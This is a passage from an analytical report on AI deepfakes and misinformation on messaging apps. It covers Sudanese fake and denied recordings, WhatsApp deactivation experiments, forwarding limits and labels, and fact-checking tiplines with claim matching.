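| The recording is AI-made or otherwise fake | 10.3% |
| Other | 2.1% |

These percentages fit a total of 146 reasons in 87 comments. If that total is right, about 24 of the distrusting comments accepted the recording or did not question it. One commenter defended the army's use of buildings near military sites, arguing that the enemy would bomb them anyway. Together with the ten or so trusting comments, about 34 of 106 comments, almost a third, treated the fake as real or did not challenge it. Only about 15 called it fake.

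Other Sudanese fakes fooled people whose job is to check facts. African Arguments reports that Obai Alsadig faked a recording of Hemedti's side plotting a coup with civilian politicians, as satire and to show how easy such fakes were to make. Journalists and national television later presented it as real.

### Dismissing a real recording

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a real recording as AI-made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits the phrase to the legal scholars Chesney and Citron and treats the dividend as the probability that a genuine-looking recording, such as one that has passed a detector, is fake. The higher this probability, the more reasonable it is to doubt any such recording.

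Suppose a detector clears 95% of real recordings and 20% of fakes. If 1% of 10,000 recordings are fake, it clears 9,405 real ones and 20 fakes, so 0.2% of the recordings it clears are fake. If 25% are fake, it clears 7,125 real ones and 500 fakes, and that share rises to 6.6%.

Now suppose that 90% of the real recordings carry a digital signature that proves where they came from, so nobody can plausibly deny them. Among unsigned recordings, about 712 real ones and 500 fakes now pass, which raises the dividend on an unsigned recording to 41%. If a villager filmed a soldier on an old phone that cannot sign recordings, the video would be easier to dismiss than before.

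In 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol posted a statement claiming that his opponents had used AI and samples of his voice to make a leaked recording. The recording was real. In it, he mocked the army's leader and said he was open to offers from the Rapid Support Forces. Of the 105 comments Mohamed analysed, 91.4% rejected Ardol's claim and 1.9% accepted it.

The most common reason commenters gave for rejecting Ardol's claim that the recording was fake was that AI could not have made it. One pointed to the overlapping voices in a three-way conversation, which seemed beyond the software of the time. Others told Ardol to stand by his words, and one replied that he was too unimportant for anyone to fake. The technical argument was a good one in 2023, but generators have since improved, so it would be harder to use against a politician who made the same claim today.

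The probability model fits Ardol's failure, since his excuse was weak when fakes were rare, but it does not fit what happened with Hemedti. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that he was dead and that every new recording of him was AI-made. In other versions, a twin or a humanoid robot was standing in for him. Independent analysis found the recordings genuine. Yet in a Beam Reports survey that Mohamed cites, only 52.6% of the 378 people who had seen a later video of him thought it was real. The rest disbelieved it or were unsure, and some of them may have suspected a double rather than AI.

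Deepfakes were rare in both cases, so their number cannot explain why one denial failed and the other partly succeeded. Mohamed attributes the difference to motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion. Many people wanted Hemedti dead, as punishment or because they hoped it would end the war, and a third of respondents had felt happy at the news. Few people wanted to help Ardol. On her reading, people who appear skilled at detecting fakes are instead acting on loyalty and distrust of the source. People rejected the al-Burhan clone mostly because it came from someone they considered hostile, and they might well have believed a fake that flattered their own side.

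However, distrusting a source is not necessarily a sign of bias. Gould's caption got a basic fact about al-Burhan wrong, and a careful reader with no loyalties could have doubted the recording for that reason. To show bias, a researcher would have to find that the same people accepted an equally poor source when they liked its story. The researcher could test this with the Lahore design, but not with comments on separate events.

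The data also have several weaknesses. People who comment on X are probably more political than those who only read, and the most-liked comments overrepresent popular views. The main analysis covers two posts, and Mohamed was the only coder, applying the scheme in three passes. Neither post presented a genuine recording as genuine, so there is no baseline for how much distrust an ordinary true post would attract. The Hemedti figure comes from a survey, so comparing it directly with shares of comments is risky.

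### When the sender is someone you trust

In a closed group, the source is often a relative or respected elder rather than a foreign presenter, so the cue that led Sudanese commenters to reject the al-Burhan clone may instead lead group members to believe a fake. *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa’s 2024 Elections* (Gondwe, 2025) analysed 22,384 messages from 47 politically active groups. Research assistants joined some groups through public links and others with the administrator's permission.

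One deepfake in these groups showed Joe Biden threatening sanctions if the African National Congress won. Another showed Donald Trump endorsing the uMkhonto weSizwe party, whose supporters celebrated the endorsement as a diplomatic breakthrough. Gondwe found that members treated messages, even inaccurate ones, as credible when they came from administrators and respected people. When someone posted a fact-check, members often dismissed it as propaganda or foreign interference.

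This supports Mohamed's view that allegiance matters more than the quality of the fake. But Gondwe could observe only what people wrote, and he draws on a theory that people who disagree with their group tend to keep quiet. If the theory is right, many silent members may have doubted the videos, and the messages make the groups look more credulous than they were. Political groups are also probably more partisan than the family and neighbourhood groups where many people get their news.

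### What happens when people see less

To find out whether exposure to false messages changes beliefs, researchers have to vary exposure at random. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, did this with more than 700 WhatsApp users in Brazil before the 2022 presidential election. They asked a random group to turn off the automatic download of pictures, audio and video for three weeks and not to open any by hand, which was more practical than asking them to give up WhatsApp altogether. They also monitored whether participants complied.

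After the election, participants saw eight headlines, four true and four false, and said which they had come across and which they believed. The group without media recalled fewer of the false rumours, by 0.38 standard deviations, or just over a third of the typical spread between participants. It also recalled less true news, but the drop was smaller. Accuracy in judging the headlines, political polarisation and well-being did not change significantly.

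The average combines two opposite effects. Among people who had been getting political content on WhatsApp several times a day, those without media became better at identifying false rumours, but among people who rarely got any, those without media became worse. Perhaps the second group had relied on occasional real news from the app to judge rumours. Each half of the experiment had only a few hundred people, so this result is tentative and needs further testing.

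Ventura and Tucker (2025) acknowledge in *Deactivation Experiments* that the Brazilian study was small and covered one country. Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues (2025) describe a 2024 follow-up in *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, which 2,220 people completed: 653 in India, 742 in South Africa and 825 in Brazil. For four weeks before an election, some participants avoided media on WhatsApp, and others limited their total use of the app to a few minutes a day. The comparison group changed its habits for only three days.

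The results were much the same. Participants saw fewer rumours and less abuse, but also less real news, and their accuracy and political attitudes did not shift. Unlike in 2022, they felt better, especially if they spent the time offline. Losing real news is a drawback. VoxDev, which summarises development research, reports evidence from India that social media groups can improve voters' knowledge, though they may also deepen polarisation.

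Participants' accuracy did not improve after a month of seeing fewer rumours. This is hard to reconcile with a strong illusory truth effect, in which exposure alone makes people believe a claim, and it fits better with the idea that people judge political rumours largely by what they already think. However, three or four weeks may be too short to undo years of messages, and participants could still hear the same rumours from friends. The headlines also covered rumours in general, not deepfakes, so a convincing fake of an unfamiliar kind might still have a larger effect.

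An average over a few thousand people also cannot rule out severe harm to a few. Sudan Tribune (2026) reports that a man named al-Sayyid read on an unverified Facebook page that fighters were about to wipe out his neighbourhood. He fled with his sick mother. On the way, robbers took their money, their phones and her medical supplies, and she died of complications from diabetes. The warning was false, and writing it did not require AI. In a war, a single false message can lead to someone's death even if it does not change public opinion.

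### Deepfake fraud

The harm from fraud also falls on a small number of people. On 19 October 2026 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre warned of Facebook and Instagram advertisements with deepfake videos of Narendra Modi, the finance minister and the chief ministers of several states. Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026) reports that the videos promised money from invented welfare schemes and that victims lost money through UPI, India's instant payment system. The centre's analysts had detected a rise in such frauds.

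Belief surveys would miss a fraud that persuades very few people, even though it could still be profitable. In a hypothetical example, a million people see a video advertisement and one in 10,000 sends the fraudster 2,000 rupees. The fraudster collects 200,000 rupees from 100 victims. At that rate, an experiment the size of the three-country WhatsApp study would include 0.2 victims on average, and most likely none.

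The habits that protected Sudanese commenters are also weaker here. Politicians do announce welfare schemes, so the story is plausible, and trust in Modi makes the offer more convincing. People who need the money have a strong reason to hope it is true. The centre advised people to look schemes up on official government websites. This is sound advice, but following it takes mobile data and time that many poorer phone users lack.

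Meta can remove such advertisements, but not a cloned voice in a private WhatsApp message. Listeners often mistake a clone for the real speaker, so listening more carefully is unlikely to help much. Someone who gets a voice note from a cousin asking for money is better off calling the cousin on a number they already have.

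## Forwarding limits and labels

A fake shared in one family group can do only limited harm until someone forwards it. Since 2018, WhatsApp has slowed forwarding and labelled messages that have been forwarded many times.

### How an encrypted app counts forwards

According to WABetaInfo, a site that follows changes to WhatsApp, each message carries a hidden counter, which goes up by one on the new copy when someone forwards it. The counter does not record who created the message or who sent it before. It travels with the encrypted message, so the receiving phone can read it after decryption, show a label and restrict further forwarding. WhatsApp's server does not need access to the message's content.

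WhatsApp labels a message "Forwarded" after the first forward. Once the message has passed through a chain of five or more chats, the app shows a double arrow and the words "Forwarded many times", according to WhatsApp's *How to prevent the spread of misinformation*.

The counter measures the length of a forwarding chain, not a message's popularity. If a thousand people each forward the same original photograph once, each copy has a count of one and none gets the stronger label. A notice that five people forward one after another does get it, even if few other people see the notice.

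Researchers can see forwarding counts in donated messages. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, report them for about 4.8 million messages from groups in Uttar Pradesh. About 76% of the messages had never been forwarded, 17% had a count of one, and only 1.5% had a count of five or more. The dataset appears to overlap with the one behind the 1% estimate for AI images.

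### The limits since 2018

Before July 2018, a WhatsApp user could forward a message to as many as 256 people at once, according to MIT Technology Review. That year, rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp in India, and mobs killed more than two dozen innocent people. WhatsApp responded with the first of several limits on forwarding.

| Date | Most chats to which a user can forward at once |
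|---|---|
| July 2018 | 20 worldwide, 5 in India |
| January 2019 | 5 worldwide |
| April 2020 | 1 for messages already forwarded many times |
| May 2022 | 1 group for any message already forwarded at least once |

WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) announced the Indian limit and the removal of the quick forward button beside pictures and videos in India. Fortune (2018) gives the figure of 20 for other countries, and DW's *WhatsApp restricts message forwarding* (2019) reports the cut from 20 to five. WhatsApp introduced the 2020 limit early in the pandemic, when it reported a sharp increase in forwarding that users found overwhelming. It described the 2022 rule in response to questions from the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit, about how it was preparing for elections.

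All these limits apply to a single act of forwarding, so a user can still send a message to many chats by forwarding it repeatedly. To reach 300 groups, someone would have to forward a message 60 times under the limit of five, or 300 times under the limit of one. Most people would give up, but a paid campaigner might not, and software could do the forwarding automatically.

### The arithmetic of spread

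The effect of a limit depends on how many new readers each reader brings in:

new readers per reader = chance of forwarding × chats × members per chat

Each round of forwarding reaches more people than the last if the result is above 1, and the message dies out if it is below 1. The table uses made-up forwarding probabilities and groups of 50 members.

| Chance that a reader forwards | 20 chats | 5 chats | 1 chat |
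|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

In the first row, the limit determines whether the rumour spreads or dies out. Fifty readers of a mildly interesting rumour bring in 200 more under the limit of 20, who bring in 800, who bring in 3,200. Under the limit of one, the same fifty bring in ten, who bring in two. The second row might describe an alarming video that one reader in 20 forwards. The strictest limit cuts the number of new readers each reader brings in by 95%, but that still leaves 2.5, so the video keeps spreading.

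The formula does not account for overlapping membership. People who share one group often share others, so many of the readers it counts as new will have seen the message already. It also assumes that everyone who forwards a message uses the full allowance. Someone who only forwards things to a sister and a church group would not notice a cut from 20 chats to five.

It also matters when a limit starts to apply. Suppose someone posts the alarming video in one group of 50, and everyone who forwards it sends it only to groups of 50. Under the 2020 rules, readers could send it to five chats at once until the count reached five. With the same invented numbers, the fifth round of forwarding would bring in about 15 million readers before the strict limit applied. Under the 2022 rule, only the first round can go to five groups, and the fifth brings in about 24,000 readers. The 2022 change was the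 least publicised, but it may have done the most to slow a message that many people want to share, provided that they don't get around the limit by forwarding it again.

WhatsApp has also increased the last term in the formula, group size. The maximum rose from 256 members to 1,024, and then to 1,500 in November 2026 (Moon, 2026, *WhatsApp's group chats can now have up to 1,500 members*). One forward to a full group of 1,500 reaches more people than 20 forwards to groups of 50. Most groups are far smaller, but even in the median Uttar Pradesh group of 104 members, a message under the limit of one keeps growing if more than about one reader in 104 forwards it, compared with one in 50 in the table's smaller groups.

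### A simulation built on real groups

Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested the limits on a network with overlapping group membership. They joined public political groups around elections in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and linked any two groups that shared a member. The data covered 5,839 groups and 362,739 users in India, 414 groups in Brazil and 217 in Indonesia. Some Indian users belonged to more than 300 groups.

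The researchers then borrowed a model from the study of epidemics, in which each user is in one of three states:

- A susceptible user has not seen the message.
- An exposed user has received it in some group but has not shared it.
- An infected user has shared it.

Three parameters govern the spread. Virality (α) is the probability that an exposed user shares the message. β is the rate at which exposed users become infected, which overlaps with α in the paper's description. The forwarding limit (φ) is the maximum number of groups to which an infected user can send the message, and the researchers set it at 5, 20 or 256. Each simulation starts with one randomly chosen infected user. That user's forwards expose everyone in the receiving groups, some of those people forward the message, and the process repeats.

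In one set of simulations, a message could infect the whole network within 60 rounds, and forwarding limits slowed it only slightly. When Melo and colleagues varied the virality, limits could make the spread about ten times slower. In their conclusion, they report a delay of up to a hundredfold for a limit of five compared with a limit of 256. Highly viral messages still spread quickly.

The result is partly due to the model's design. In the basic version, users never lose interest, so a message has little reason to die out under any limit. Melo and colleagues also ran a version in which messages expire. With a limit of five and both α and β at 0.1, a message that lasted 100 rounds exposed more than half the users, and one that lasted 150 usually infected nearly all of them. This is a better test, though a one-in-ten chance of sharing is high for all but very gripping messages. They also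 found that 80% of the real images they tracked disappeared within two days, so few messages may last that long.

The researchers converted simulation rounds into minutes using the real delays between posts of the same image. In India, with the limit of five, the simulated message reached 60% of users in 200 minutes. In Brazil it took about two days to reach half, and in Indonesia more than two weeks to reach 80%. A delay is useful only if somebody publishes a correction in the meantime, and there is plenty of time for that in two weeks but not in 200 minutes.

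The Indian groups also contained more automated, spam-like posting, which helps explain the speed. Public political groups bring strangers together and tend to attract activists, so messages probably move through them faster than through family groups. Melo and colleagues argue that political campaigns use public groups to feed private ones, but they could not observe this happening. Their study came before the limit of one, which might have stopped messages that a limit of five only slowed.

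### WhatsApp's figures and what outsiders have measured

WhatsApp reported that forwards fell 25% worldwide after its early limits, and that messages forwarded many times fell by more than 70% after the April 2020 change.

Both figures count forwards, so neither measures how many false messages disappeared. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 highly forwarded messages were false and that the new limit removed 700. The remaining 300 could include all 200 false messages or none of them, depending on whether people stopped forwarding good-morning cards or rumours. Some people may also have saved a picture and sent it as a new one, which lowers the count of forwards but not the number of copies in circulation.

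Outsiders cannot check either number. Poynter (2019) quotes Fabrício Benevenuto, a computer scientist who worked on the simulation, as saying that nobody knew whether WhatsApp had tested the limit of five before imposing it, or how effective the limit had been. For six months India had a limit of five while other countries had 20, so WhatsApp could have measured the effect by comparing how forwarding changed in each. When it announced the worldwide limit, WhatsApp mentioned a six-month evaluation but reported only that forwards had fallen significantly.

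The best later measurement comes from Brazil, where *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups. Forwards made up a substantial part of the traffic, and the paper concluded that users could easily get around the limits. Among duplicates of media that had carried the "forwarded many times" label somewhere in the data, 59% lacked it.

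Some labels may be missing because people evade them, but the way the counter works would also leave some copies unlabeled. If a video reaches one group through six chats and another through two, only the copy that passed through six gets the label. Either way, a member who relies on the label will miss more than half the copies of media that have gone viral elsewhere. The study covers public groups full of political enthusiasts, who have more reason than most people to learn how to avoid the label.

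### How people read the labels

The labels do not indicate whether a message is true. Liu and colleagues report that in Uttar Pradesh, a professional fact-checker examined 2,019 items that carried the stronger label in late 2023 and classed only 401 of them, about one in five, as misinformation.

A label could still help if it made people pause. Tandoc, Rosenthal and colleagues (2022), in *Moving Forward Against Misinformation or Stepping Back?*, showed 266 WhatsApp users in Singapore two messages about homosexuality, a divisive subject there, one with a forwarded label and one without. Participants rated the labelled message slightly less credible, at roughly 3.3 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale. WhatsApp funded the research.

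The messages took sides on a moral question, so the experiment could not test whether the label helps people tell true messages from false ones. A label that lowers belief in every message equally would produce the same result, and it would make people doubt a genuine flood warning as much as a hoax. In interviews with 65 users, the researchers found that people connected the label with originality and sincerity. This makes sense for a birthday greeting, where forwarding suggests less effort, but it has little to do with accuracy.

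The stronger label might even attract some readers. Tandoc and colleagues point out that people on Facebook and Twitter tend to take a high number of shares as a recommendation, and "forwarded many times" could give the same impression of popularity. *Misinformation on Personal Messaging* (2024), from Loughborough University's Everyday Misinformation Project, reports a nationally representative survey of 2,000 members of the British public on how they interpret both labels. Britain and Singapore are better served by fact-checkers than most of the places where rumours on WhatsApp have led to killings, and their users may interpret the labels differently from people elsewhere. In the Uttar Pradesh groups, about a quarter of all messages were forwards, so members see the ordinary label often and may have stopped noticing it.

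The absence of a forwarding label can also mislead. When someone makes a voice clone and posts it directly in a group, its forward count is zero, so it looks like something the sender recorded. This helps a fraudster who is imitating a cousin.

### Ways around the counter

The simplest workaround is to save a video and upload it again, which resets the forwarding count to zero. People may do this innocently, for example when they find a clip on Facebook and want their family to see it. A campaign can do it deliberately whenever the limits start to slow a message.

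AI makes forwarding limits easier to get around. A campaigner can generate 50 pictures of the same invented riot and post each in a different group, and each picture starts its own forwarding count. Interviewees in Taiwan described networks that already used AI to reword one message many times. So far the limits may matter less for AI images than for other material, since AI images in Uttar Pradesh carried the "forwarded many times" label less often.

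Other features reach large audiences without any forwarding. A broadcast list lets a user send one message to up to 256 contacts. In 2025 WhatsApp planned to test a monthly limit on broadcasts, such as 30, according to Tempo's *WhatsApp to Restrict Broadcast Message Limits, Including for Business Users* (2025). Thirty messages to a full list would still come to 7,680 deliveries a month. Meta suggested Status updates or channels for users who wanted to reach more people. A channel is a one-way feed that any number of people can follow, and the forwarding limits apply only when a follower forwards a post from it.

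Brazilian researchers who have monitored messaging apps since 2018 are sceptical of the whole effort. In *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil*, they argue that some of WhatsApp's restrictions were for show, because the company later added larger groups and Communities, which let people share a message across several groups at once. Telegram, its competitor, allows groups of up to 200,000 members. The criticism seems too harsh on the forwarding limits themselves, which make mass forwarding more work for everyone. But it is fair to judge WhatsApp by the combined effect of its features, which nobody outside the company can measure.

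The same researchers propose a label based on content that would leave encryption intact. Each phone would store a list of digital fingerprints of pictures fact-checkers had already found to be false. Before the user sent a picture, the phone would compare it with the list and could add a warning or restrict sharing. This would catch an old hoax that someone had uploaded again, which the counter does not detect. However, a newly generated picture of the same hoax would have a different fingerprint and escape detection, and the method would help little in languages with hardly any fact-checks.

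### The cost to true and urgent messages

Forwarding limits apply equally to a rumour, an appeal for blood donors and a notice that a clinic has moved. WhatsApp acknowledged to the Mozilla Foundation that many of its limits affect harmless messages, and in 2020 it defended forwarding as a way to share useful information, jokes and prayers.

Most messages are harmless, even among the most forwarded. The fact-checker in Uttar Pradesh classed 1,149 of the 2,019 viral items as normal, including greetings, advertisements, local news and religious messages. Another 111 were hate speech and 116 were political propaganda.

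There is some evidence that harmful messages travel further, in which case the limits would restrict them more. Liu and colleagues used the times at which each item appeared in different groups to estimate its path as a branching tree. Misinformation averaged 3.68 branches at each point and 4.86 layers, against 3.47 and 4.77 for harmless viral messages. These small differences multiply from layer to layer, so a tree with the first pair of values covers nearly one and a half times as many groups. However, the researchers assumed that they could see only about 2% of the groups, and in their own tests the method overestimated the depth of short chains by 17% to 25%, so the finding that misinformation spread further is more reliable than the estimated sizes of the trees.

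The spread arithmetic also suggests a less welcome effect of forwarding limits, which is that they first stop the messages few people want to pass on, whether or not those messages are true. In the table's invented example, one reader in 20 forwards an alarming rumour and one in 250 forwards the sober correction. Under a limit of one chat, each reader of the rumour leads to 2.5 new readers on average, while each reader of the correction leads to only 0.2, so the correction dies out. Under the old limit of 20 chats, the correction would have grown too, though far more slowly than the rumour.

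A true warning about a flood or an armed attack may be gripping enough to keep spreading, but the limits slow it at every step. A member who receives a forwarded correction now has to forward it five times to reach five groups that have seen the rumour.

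## Tiplines

A group member who doubts a forwarded message can send it to a tipline, where fact-checkers or their software reply in the same app. Fact-checkers use tiplines to find out what circulates in chats they cannot read and to inform the people who ask. There is good evidence that much of the most popular material reaches tiplines, but very little on whether the replies change what people believe or reach anyone besides the person who asked.

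### From a forwarded message to a reply

Suppose a woman in Lucknow receives a picture of a queue outside a bank, with a caption saying the bank has failed. She forwards it to a tipline's number as she would to a friend. She may then get an automatic menu with a choice of languages and a description of what the service does.

Software then compares the picture and caption with items that fact-checkers have already dealt with, a step called claim matching. If it finds a match, she gets the existing fact-check within seconds. Otherwise the message joins a queue, where staff set aside greetings and spam, group copies of the same item and decide what to check. A fact-checker might look for the original photograph, ring the bank and write an article. The software then sends the article to everyone who submitted the same item.

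Meedan, a non-profit that makes software for fact-checkers, ran an early large trial of this process with support from WhatsApp and Facebook. From October 2019, AFP, Africa Check, BOOM and India Today used Meedan's Check software to run tiplines in four languages. By June 2020 people had sent more than 180,000 messages, and Meedan based its report on nearly 5,700 fact-checks in India, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria. That is about 32 messages per fact-check, so the service depended heavily on many people asking about the same thing. An editor at India Today said that thousands of messages used to overwhelm the team and that the software now gave most readers a fast reply.

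### How claim matching works

People rarely send exactly the text that a fact-checker wrote about. For text, the software therefore turns each message into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. A language model produces the lists, and it gives similar lists to messages with similar meanings, even if the wording or language differs. The software then calculates how closely two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

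similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (5, 0) score 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6. If the threshold for a match is 0.9, only the first pair counts as the same claim. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong matches but misses more reworded copies.

Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, used software with a threshold of 0.9 to group messages from India. A journalist read three messages from each of 559 groups, and in 98% of the groups all three made the same claim. The software therefore seldom joined unrelated messages, but this check did not measure how many true matches it missed. In earlier tests, which counted both kinds of error, the same model scored an average of 0.85 out of 1 on English and Hindi but only 0.73 over all its languages,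 which also included Bengali, Marathi, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. People who write in those other languages are thus more likely to wait for an answer that already exists, or to get the wrong one.

Small differences in writing also matter. *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (Hale, Belisario and colleagues, 2024) found that published fact-checks had correct accents and capital letters while ordinary messages often did not, and that this was enough to spoil matches. The researchers fixed this by removing both from all the text. Long messages are harder to deal with. One popular message about bribery at Brazil's election court averaged 3,945 characters and contained a list of accusations, so a fact-check of a single claim would not settle it.

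For pictures, both teams used PDQ, a Facebook program that reduces an image to a string of ones and zeros. The string changes little when someone saves the picture in another format or alters it slightly. Kazemi and colleagues treated two pictures as the same if fewer than 31 digits differed. The method works well for an old photograph that people keep sharing, but not for a newly generated picture of the same event.

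Hale and colleagues matched videos with a program that compares the pictures and ignores the sound. If someone lays a cloned voice over real footage of a politician, such a program could match the fake to the original, and a tipline that relied on it could send the wrong reply. Software can match voice notes by transcribing them, if the speech recognition works for the speaker's dialect. But a clone and a real recording of the same words have the same transcript, so a match shows that someone has checked those words but doesn't show that the voice is real.

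### The tipline in India's 2019 election

Kazemi and colleagues studied Checkpoint, a research project that ran a WhatsApp tipline around India's 2019 general election. PROTO, an Indian media organisation, led the project, using Meedan's software and technical help from WhatsApp. News reports and Facebook advertisements included the tipline's number, and PROTO told people it could answer some of their messages. Over four months, the tipline received 157,995 messages, about 1,300 a day.

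The researchers compared these messages with text and images from more than 5,000 public groups about Indian politics in the same months to see how much of WhatsApp the tipline covered. The tipline had received 67% of the images shared over 100 times in the public groups and 23% of the popular text messages, though the text figure seems to rest on only 119 messages. Published Indian fact-checks, together with the tweets they examined, matched 12 of the 119, or 10%. Fact-checkers who relied on Facebook and Twitter to choose their stories were therefore missing much of what was popular on WhatsApp.

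The tipline often received images before they appeared in any of the public groups the researchers monitored. This was true of about half of all images, and about 80% of the tenth that people shared most in those groups. The images that arrived early had probably been circulating in private chats or in public groups outside the sample.

Among items that appeared both on the tipline and in the public groups, 38.9% of image shares and 32% of text shares came after somebody had submitted the item. Even instant fact-checks would have come too late to influence more than 60% of the shares. This is hard to reconcile with the finding about the most popular images, unless the few that reached the groups before the tipline were shared far more than the rest.

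Only about a quarter of the distinct images sent to the tipline also appeared in the public groups. The others may have come from family and neighbourhood chats, where fact-checkers most need help, though some may have come from Facebook or elsewhere. Both the tipline and the groups were about politics during an election, so the overlap would probably be smaller for health rumours or local scares.

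The study shows what a tipline can reveal, but the researchers had no record of the replies, so they couldn't tell whether it helped the people who wrote to it. Several of the researchers worked for Meedan, which supplied the software. Scott Hale, Meedan's research director, also worked on the Brazilian study and on the study of India's 2021 elections described next. These ties don't make the counts wrong, but the field would benefit from research by people with no stake in tiplines.

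### Six tiplines in 2021

*WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* covers the tiplines of six fact-checking organisations in the Ekta consortium. Five Indian states and territories held elections from March to May 2021, during a devastating wave of COVID-19. The researchers analysed 580 text claims that 451 users had submitted and fact-checkers had processed.

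| Language | Claims | Average days to a fact-check | Rated true, false or partly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 271 | 2.15 | 36% |
| Hindi | 199 | 2.98 | 26% |
| Telugu | 110 | 3.2 | 43% |

Across all languages, the paper gives an average of 2.92 days between a claim's first arrival and the fact-check, with about 94% finished within four days. (The figures for the separate languages imply a slightly lower average, about 2.6 days.)

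Of the 580 claims, 196 (about a third) received a verdict. The rest got ratings such as "out of scope", "inconclusive" or "please send more". Some of these messages were impossible to answer, such as a request for the full news of India, but others were serious. One person wrote about a hospital's negligence, and another said the matter was grave and asked to talk to somebody. If the three-day average includes quick replies such as "out of scope", proper fact-checks took longer than that on average.

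The elections took place in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry, but none of Assamese, Malayalam, Tamil or Bengali reached the researchers' minimum of 100 claims. Nearly half the claims were in English, which most Indians do not speak. The study includes only claims that fact-checkers processed, so it cannot show whether few people asked in those languages or whether people asked and no one was available to answer.

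No user in the data sent claims to more than one organisation, but only 59 of the 451 users sent more than one claim, so the rest could not have. Hale and colleagues had better evidence from Brazil. They studied 6,383 people who had sent at least two messages to any of three tiplines, and 93% of them used only one. Since people rarely use more than one tipline, a fact-check by one organisation will not help most of another's users unless the two share their work. Meedan has built a feature for this, called shared feeds.

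### When a team cannot keep up

Suppose a tipline gets 1,000 messages a day, and its software matches 600 of them with existing fact-checks and answers at once. The other 400 are versions of 100 distinct items, each sent by four people. If the team can finish 15 items a day, 60 more people eventually get an answer, and the 340 who sent the other 85 items get none.

Fifteen fact-checks a day is ambitious. The four organisations in Meedan's project together produced 5,700 in nearly nine months, an average of about 20 a day, or five each.

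Staff can answer more people by starting with the items submitted most often. If the 15 most popular items accounted for 200 of the 400 messages, only 200 people would go without an answer. Popular claims were repeated often in the Indian data from 2019, where 9,604 messages contained only 257 distinct claims, or about 37 messages per claim. People submitted one of these claims 2,121 times, in 213 wordings and five languages. It advised voters missing from the electoral roll to ask for a "challenge vote".

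However, those 257 claims all came from groups of matching items with at least five different wordings. In Brazil, 78% of groups contained only one item. A team that checks the most popular claims first will rarely reach these single items, so people who ask about a rumour in one town or in a language with few speakers lose out.

Advertising a tipline doesn't solve this. It might seem that extra users would mostly send things the fact-checkers already have, but Hale and colleagues found that the number of new text claims grew almost in proportion to the number of users. In the invented example, doubling the users would then have this effect:

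| Per day | Now | Twice the users |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Answered at once | 600 | 1,200 |
| New items | 100 | 200 |
| New items the team finishes | 15 | 15 |
| New items left unanswered | 85 | 185 |

Twice as many people get an instant answer, but 740 now get none, assuming four senders per item as before. Some of them may not ask again. Demand is also uneven. Messages to the Brazilian tiplines peaked on the two voting days, when an answer a few days later is useless.

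Questions about a rumour arrive much faster than fact-checks. In the 2019 data, half of a claim's submissions arrived within about five hours on average, and 90% within 128 hours, or just over five days. If the timing was similar in 2021, a fact-check that took almost three days came out well after most people had asked, and they would have had plenty of time to forward the message before getting an answer.

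### Who uses a tipline

During Brazil's 2022 election, 14,959 people sent 49,422 items to the three tiplines over two and a half months. The country had about 148 million internet users, so roughly one in 10,000 used them. Just over half of the tipline users sent a single item, and the most active sent 299. Five percent of users supplied 41% of the distinct items.

Low use of tiplines matters a great deal for informing the public, but less for finding out what circulates, because one alert person can supply an item that thousands have seen. In the invented table in the opening section, 30 of every 1,000 readers asked somebody about a message. The true figure for tiplines alone is probably far lower.

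Promotion can raise the number of queries. Brazil's election court ran its own WhatsApp chatbot, which WhatsApp promoted heavily and millions of Brazilians used. The bot let people send questions to fact-checkers and received 223,621 queries, more than four times as many as the three tiplines together. The texts averaged 35 characters, against 637 on the tiplines, and many read like web searches, such as "ballot security", "place of voting" and "Lula thief". Thousands of people sent the example the bot suggested. Only 18% of the videos sent to the bot or the tiplines were sent to both, and for images the overlap was 1%.

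Voice notes made up under 3% of what people sent to the Brazilian tiplines. The Pakistani workers in the study by Sohail and colleagues wanted to use voice rather than text, so this small share may mean that the people who most need a spoken answer are not using tiplines. It may also mean that few voice notes were circulating, or that people trusted the ones they heard.

Evidence from rural India suggests that fact-checks reach few people there. In *Fact-checks are for the Top 0.1%*, Seelam, Paul Choudhury and colleagues (2024) examined the reach, awareness and relevance of fact-checks in villages where many people are new to the internet. The organisations they studied used WhatsApp tiplines and bots with rural users in mind because the app is common and simple. The paper's title, which is a quotation, suggests that very few of these users are reached. *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp*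 (2024) reports that fact-checkers had already debunked much of the misinformation in rural caste-based groups, and concludes that the fact-checks were not reaching members. That is the most likely explanation, but members could also have seen the fact-checks and ignored them.

### Whether the answers change beliefs

A tipline could help by correcting the person who asks or by giving that person something to post in the group. Researchers studying real tiplines have measured almost nothing about either effect.

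Tipline users seem to want answers. In both Indian studies, users wrote again to chase a reply. In Brazil, the largest group of similar texts was 858 messages thanking the fact-checkers. The senders may have changed their minds, but someone who already suspected a hoax would be just as pleased to have it confirmed.

Researchers can separate the two with an experiment that compares what people believe with and without the service. *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024) describes one in which 527 residents of Singapore used a chatbot that offered fact-checks in a messaging app. Results from such a well-served place might not apply in rural Bihar. More importantly, researchers give participants the service, so an experiment can test whether people believe an answer, but not whether they would have known about the tipline, doubted the message and bothered to ask.

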